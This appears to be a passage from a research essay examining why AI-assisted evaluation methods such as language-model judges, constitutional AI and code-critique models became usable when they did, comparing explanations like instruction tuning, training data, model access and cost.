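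*OpenAI's Alignment Plan is not S.M.A.R.T* (2023) objects that the plan "is not time-bound" and has no criteria for moving from one step to the next. Its author offered a bet in the comments, doubting that AI would spend more than three months able to contribute to alignment research at the level of the book *Superintelligence* but unable to drive from New York to San Francisco without help. That claim is testable, but it is not about language-model judges or critique models.

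*Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* argues that evaluating alignment research is difficult at present, even though it might be easier than producing it. This matters for forecasting because a task can be easier to evaluate than to perform and still be too hard for the available evaluators to evaluate well.

In mid-2023, OpenAI created a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and set a goal of solving the problem "within four years", according to the announcement quoted by 80,000 Hours. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Filan (2023) interviewed Leike about the plan and its deadline. The deadline was for a much larger problem than getting any of the four methods to work, so we can't infer from it when they should have worked.

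Only Bai and colleagues named a model size. They wrote in December 2022 that the trends suggested models with more than 52 billion parameters would be competitive with human-trained preference models at picking the better answer. This is the best prediction in this group because it gave a threshold and could have been wrong. Kundu and colleagues' later results with 175 billion parameters support it indirectly. But the prediction gave no advance notice. It appeared in the same paper as the working method, and models of the required size already existed, such as GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, so someone could have run the experiment that month.

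### Other explanations of the dates

If the gap did not determine when these methods became usable, something else did, and several explanations fit part of the record.

**Instruction following** could explain why three of the methods appeared between December 2022 and September 2023. A judge or reviser has to do what its prompt asks, and models trained for this became common only in 2022. The training took few resources once researchers knew how to do it. OpenAI put the requirement at less than 2% of the computation used to pre-train GPT-3 and about 20,000 hours of human feedback. This explanation fits the revision stage of constitutional AI well, since that stage needed a helpful assistant, but it fits the comparison stage less well because the judge there was a plain language model with a few examples in its prompt.

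Chain of thought explains little about the first dates. It made the constitutional AI judges more accurate, but the assistant trained without it was nearly as harmless. It mattered much more later, when reasoning models began to judge difficult math and code.

**Training data** mattered most for critics of code, where training on planted bugs partly substituted for a larger model. The other methods first succeeded with judges that had no special training in judging, so data cannot explain those successes in the same way.

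Price probably affected how widely people used AI labels, not when the labels first worked. At the prices that Lee and colleagues estimated for summaries, the 182,831 harmlessness comparisons in constitutional AI would have cost about $122,000 to label with people and $11,000 with a model. A well-funded laboratory could have paid either amount.

**Access to strong models** fits the timing of language-model judges best. Researchers outside OpenAI could not test GPT-4 as a judge until its release in March 2023, and Zheng and colleagues published their results three months later. Lack of access cannot explain delays inside the companies that built the models, but it may have slowed work on critique models elsewhere. Saunders and colleagues warned that their experiment would be hard to repeat without large models, a lot of human data and several rounds of training.

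The remaining possibility is that **nobody had tried**. This could account for up to 15 months of the wait for critics of code, since ordinary ChatGPT already caught more planted bugs than paid reviewers. Researchers also seem to have expected worse results than they got. Leike recalls that when he began the research that became the 2017 paper, he thought it reasonably likely that learning from human preferences would not work, and that he later found assisting human evaluators easier than he had assumed. People who expect an experiment to fail may put it off, and there would be no record of the delay.

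These causes overlap, and five dates are too few to separate them. Judges came soon after GPT-4's release, so access to a strong model is the most convincing explanation for their timing. Critics of code seem to have needed both the model and the training data to reach their final result. The timing of Constitutional AI and AI preference labels is harder to explain by a lack of ability, because a rather imperfect judge was good enough for both.

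### Smaller models as a substitute for earlier ones

Comparing model sizes can test whether a method could have worked before people tried it. If it works equally well with a much smaller model, it probably didn't need the largest one. This seems true of AI preference labels, since the smallest PaLM 2 judge trained a generator about as well as the largest. Smaller models in the GPT-4 family missed more planted bugs when critiquing code, so ability probably limited how early code critics could work. The constitutional AI judges improved with size, but results from later attempts with small models were too inconsistent to show the minimum size needed.

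Using a recent small model to stand in for an older model with the same parameter count makes a method look possible earlier than it was. Developers have since improved the data and training methods, and they often train small models on the output of larger ones. A 7-billion-parameter model from 2024, for example, may be able to follow a constitution because it was trained on text that did not exist in 2021.

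Other differences work in the opposite direction. Researchers usually adjust prompts and training settings for their best model, so a smaller one may do worse than it would with settings chosen for it. An evaluator in 2021 would also have had an easier task, because that year's generators made more obvious mistakes. Researchers who pair a small evaluator with a current generator are testing it on answers it would not have had to judge in 2021.

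It is better to match models by measured ability. Saunders and colleagues did something like this when they ranked their five models by how well each predicted the contractors' work. One could likewise match a judge from 2023 to a model from 2021 that scores equally well on the same human data. Even then, the two might differ in how well they follow a prompt, which is one of the abilities a judge needs most.
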